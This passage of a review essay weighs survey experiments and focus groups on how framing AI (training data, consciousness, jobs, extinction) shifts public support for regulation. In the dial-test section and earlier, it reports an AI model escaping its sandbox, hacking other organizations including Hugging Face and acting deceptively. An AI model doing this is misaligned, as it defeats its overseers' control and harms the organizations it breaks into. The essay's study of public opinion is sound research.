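| People are involved at every stage of AI (two versions) | AI doesn't need humans | −4.4% and −6.2% |
| AI echoes society's biases | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.8% (not significant) |
| AI echoes the biases and interests of powerful people | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.5% |
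| AI amplifies society's biases | AI is unbiased | −4.0% |
| AI amplifies society's biases | Biased AI causes harm | +3.6% (marginal) |

Messages explaining that AI is only as good as its training data had effects of about 3% to 7%. Defining AI as pattern-finding was not enough to make people see that AI can be biased. An appeal to the value of justice helped people see that biased AI harms poor communities and communities of color.

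With 32 messages and several outcomes, some of these effects are probably due to chance. The institute used the usual 5% significance threshold but also considered effects that met only a 10% threshold.

In the last two waves, FrameWorks researchers also measured support for ten policies, including a right to sue companies whose AI causes harm, yearly checks for bias, and a new federal commission to regulate AI. The published results cover only people's understanding, so it is unknown whether the definition changed support for these policies. The claim that such explanations lead people toward regulation rests on interviews. For example, interviewees who had heard that AI amplifies bias suggested more government regulation, better training for programmers, and lessons in media literacy. There was no comparison group, and the interviewer had just told interviewees about a problem.

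Even with the policy results, it would be hard to tell what had caused a change. The message about human involvement ended by saying that there must be policies to ensure that AI benefits society, so anyone who supported regulation afterwards might just have agreed with that sentence. The message also mentioned people who program the AI, which might strengthen the belief that programmers write its rules. Few of the questions concerned the most serious dangers. The closest was a first-wave question about halting AI at existing companies until an independent ethical assessment was complete.

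The definition that denies consciousness may have made some people less worried about losing control of AI, which safety campaigners would not want. In focus groups and interviews, people who had said that AI thinks for itself and might take over seemed reassured to hear that it isn't conscious. FrameWorks Institute considers this a success because people could then concentrate on what humans can control. But AI's lack of consciousness is not a good reason to worry less about losing control. A system doesn't need feelings to cause damage that its makers didn't intend, as happened when AI agents broke into other organizations' computers in 2026.

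### Stories about what AI will do

Messages about the effects of AI have changed policy views more clearly. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, a 2021 survey experiment, people who read a text presenting AI as social progress supported it more than people who read one presenting it as a Pandora's box. Support was measured with questions about developing, funding and banning AI. Pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing film AIs had no effect by themselves, but they altered the effect of the texts.

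*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, which surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. The survey began by asking whether LLMs use prediction techniques, follow predefined rules, or have a form of intelligence that copies how the human brain works. Only 24% chose prediction, although a correct answer could earn them a small payment. Random guessing would have given 33%, so a wrong answer must have seemed more convincing to many respondents.

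The researchers then showed most participants a statement by a fictional politician about AI and automation. The politician promised higher productivity and new jobs in the optimistic version, predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions in the pessimistic one, and did both in the balanced one. In every version, the politician also promised suitable policies. In a control group that saw no statement, 64% thought politicians should intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

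The pessimistic statement had a small effect (d of about 0.17), but participants had read only three paragraphs, and many already supported intervention. However, they had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing, so they read it more carefully than most people read political messages.

The statements had less effect on what people were willing to do. In the control group, 45% said they would sign one of three petitions about AI. This share was about three percentage points lower after the optimistic or balanced statement and not clearly different after the pessimistic one. Only about 3% of all participants actually signed a petition. A message can therefore make people more likely to say that politicians should act without making them more likely to petition for it.

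The effect on opinions didn't last either. About two months later, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again and found no difference between the groups in demand for intervention. Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government came between the two surveys and may have made participants forget a short text about AI.

The statements had much the same effect on people who knew little about AI as on others, so a story about job losses may affect people's policy views even if they don't understand how neural networks work. But Battiston and colleagues measured people's knowledge of AI instead of changing it, so the result doesn't show what effect teaching people how AI works would have.

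Their data could also help fill a gap in the survey evidence. Participants said both how they thought LLMs work and which of nine policies they preferred, including stronger rules for AI and social media. A comparison within the control group would show whether people who think AI follows programmed rules want different policies from people who think it copies the brain. The sample is large enough to detect fairly small differences, but the policies are mostly economic and do not include a slowdown or a ban.

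Seeing what AI can do may also change policy views. Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Anelli and colleagues, who showed workers videos of a language model doing the most common core task in their own occupation, without teaching them how the model works. The videos affected support for an automation tax and for AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

### Jobs, children and extinction

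Campaigners have also compared messages about different harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (the risk that AI causes human extinction). Participants picked the most and least compelling of four messages at a time. Each person did this 15 times, seeing each message about three times on average.

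Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups. Trippenbach and colleagues say this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to relate to dangers outside their own experience. They did not test these explanations.

Participants had to choose between messages, so they could not rate everything highly, but the method yields only a ranking. A message's rank does not show whether it persuades people to support regulation, so a message about extinction could come last and still be persuasive. The researchers did not include a group that saw no messages or measure support for any policy. They also note that participants in focus groups cared about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue, often considering it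 their own responsibility to retrain.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a trial with a similar result for extinction but a different top-scoring harm. In March 2026, the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, jobs scored 58, relationship harm 38 and extinction 14. The scores presumably compare the harms with one another, so 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act. Jobs came first in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues, perhaps partly because it had no environmental message.

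The post argues that the AI safety movement should lead with local and immediate harms. But people who sign a petition because of their electricity bills may want rules for data centers, which would do little to make an AI model safer. The message that prompts the most action may not produce the most support for safety policy. The post also describes experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, in which reading about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about more immediate harms. This suggests that campaigners can talk about both.

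### When a warning becomes an incident

A real event can make a distant danger seem plausible. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on two rounds of focus groups that the research firm Engagious ran in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women. Participants turned a dial to show their reaction while they listened to a message.

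In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry about catastrophe. This convinced liberals fairly well, but not conservatives. In August, the script described how an OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox (the closed environment it was supposed to stay in), hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face, and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard about this, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a sizable persuasive effect.

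The firm gives no figures, and the story was not the only difference between the two rounds. The August script also included an acknowledgment that the risk sounded like science fiction, and a claim that AI is dehumanizing replaced one that AI makes people dumber. The groups could also have reacted differently because they were made up of different people.

The July participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe. The policies listed in August included government tests of AI systems, mandatory reports of incidents, a "kill switch" and stricter export controls on AI chips. Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than the general idea of "more regulation". If people support a kill switch without fearing catastrophe, making them more afraid can raise that support only a little. Greater fear might still affect their views on costlier measures,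 such as a slowdown.

The story of the break-ins could also have changed how participants pictured AI. It suggests that an AI can do things its makers didn't intend, which is part of what campaigners hope to convey when they say that developers don't fully understand their models. But it also makes it easy to see the AI as a deceiver with a will of its own. Several participants compared the incident to films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*, which suggests that they thought of a human-like mind at least as readily as a trained network. Engagious did not ask participants how they thought the system worked.

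### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have told a randomly chosen group of people that AI is "trained, not programmed", or that its developers can't fully explain it, and then measured support for policy. Hou and colleagues told people that nobody fully understands LLMs, but they included this in both versions of their articles and did not ask about policy. The advocates' claim that this information would lead people to support stricter rules is therefore untested.

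An experiment could test the two statements separately and together by randomly assigning participants to read one of four texts of equal length. One text would say that chatbots learn from examples and that nobody writes the rules behind their answers. Another would say that developers can explain only some of what their models do. The third would include both, and the fourth would cover a neutral subject, such as what people use chatbots for. Telling the comparison group that programmers write a chatbot's replies would be dishonest. None of the texts should mention danger or call for regulation, because readers might respond to that instead.

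A week or two before participants read the text, the researchers should ask them how chatbots work, with "don't know" as an option. They could then see whether the message about training has the most effect on people who believe chatbots follow programmed rules, as the advocates' argument implies. Asking just before the text could prompt people to invent a belief or guess the experiment's purpose.

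Afterwards, the researchers would need to check that the text had changed people's beliefs. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* includes a suitable question about whether LLMs generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word, copying text they have seen, using search engines, or following a complex set of strict rules. In that study, only people who had watched the video about the mechanism answered it. If all four groups answered it, the researchers could see which beliefs each text had changed.

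Most respondents to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys already wanted more regulation, so experiments should ask about specific policies. They could ask people to choose between each policy and a realistic alternative, covering company liability, testing before release, a slowdown, and a ban on AI smarter than humans. Learning that nobody wrote the rules an AI follows might raise support for testing but lower support for liability, if people conclude that nobody is to blame. Averaging support across the policies would hide both changes.

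The experiment would need a large sample. The pessimistic statement about jobs had an effect of about 0.17, and it included a promise of new policies. A neutral text about training would probably have a smaller effect, so 0.10 is a sensible size to plan for. With four equal groups, researchers would need about 3,100 people in total to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size from either statement.

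Researchers would need more participants to test the advocates' prediction about people who believe in programmed rules. About a third of Americans in the Searchlight survey thought programmers wrote rules for how chatbots write. If a text had an effect 0.20 larger on that third than on everyone else, researchers would need about 3,500 people to have the same chance of detecting the difference. They should also question participants again after a month or two, because the effects Battiston and colleagues found had disappeared by then.

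A fifth group could read the FrameWorks message about human involvement, without its closing call for policies. This would compare the two campaigns directly, since FrameWorks tells people that humans shape AI at every stage, while the other campaign tells them that nobody fully understands the result. A sixth group could read an explanation of how testing before release would catch a dangerous model, since explanations of how policies work raised support in the climate survey of 20 countries.
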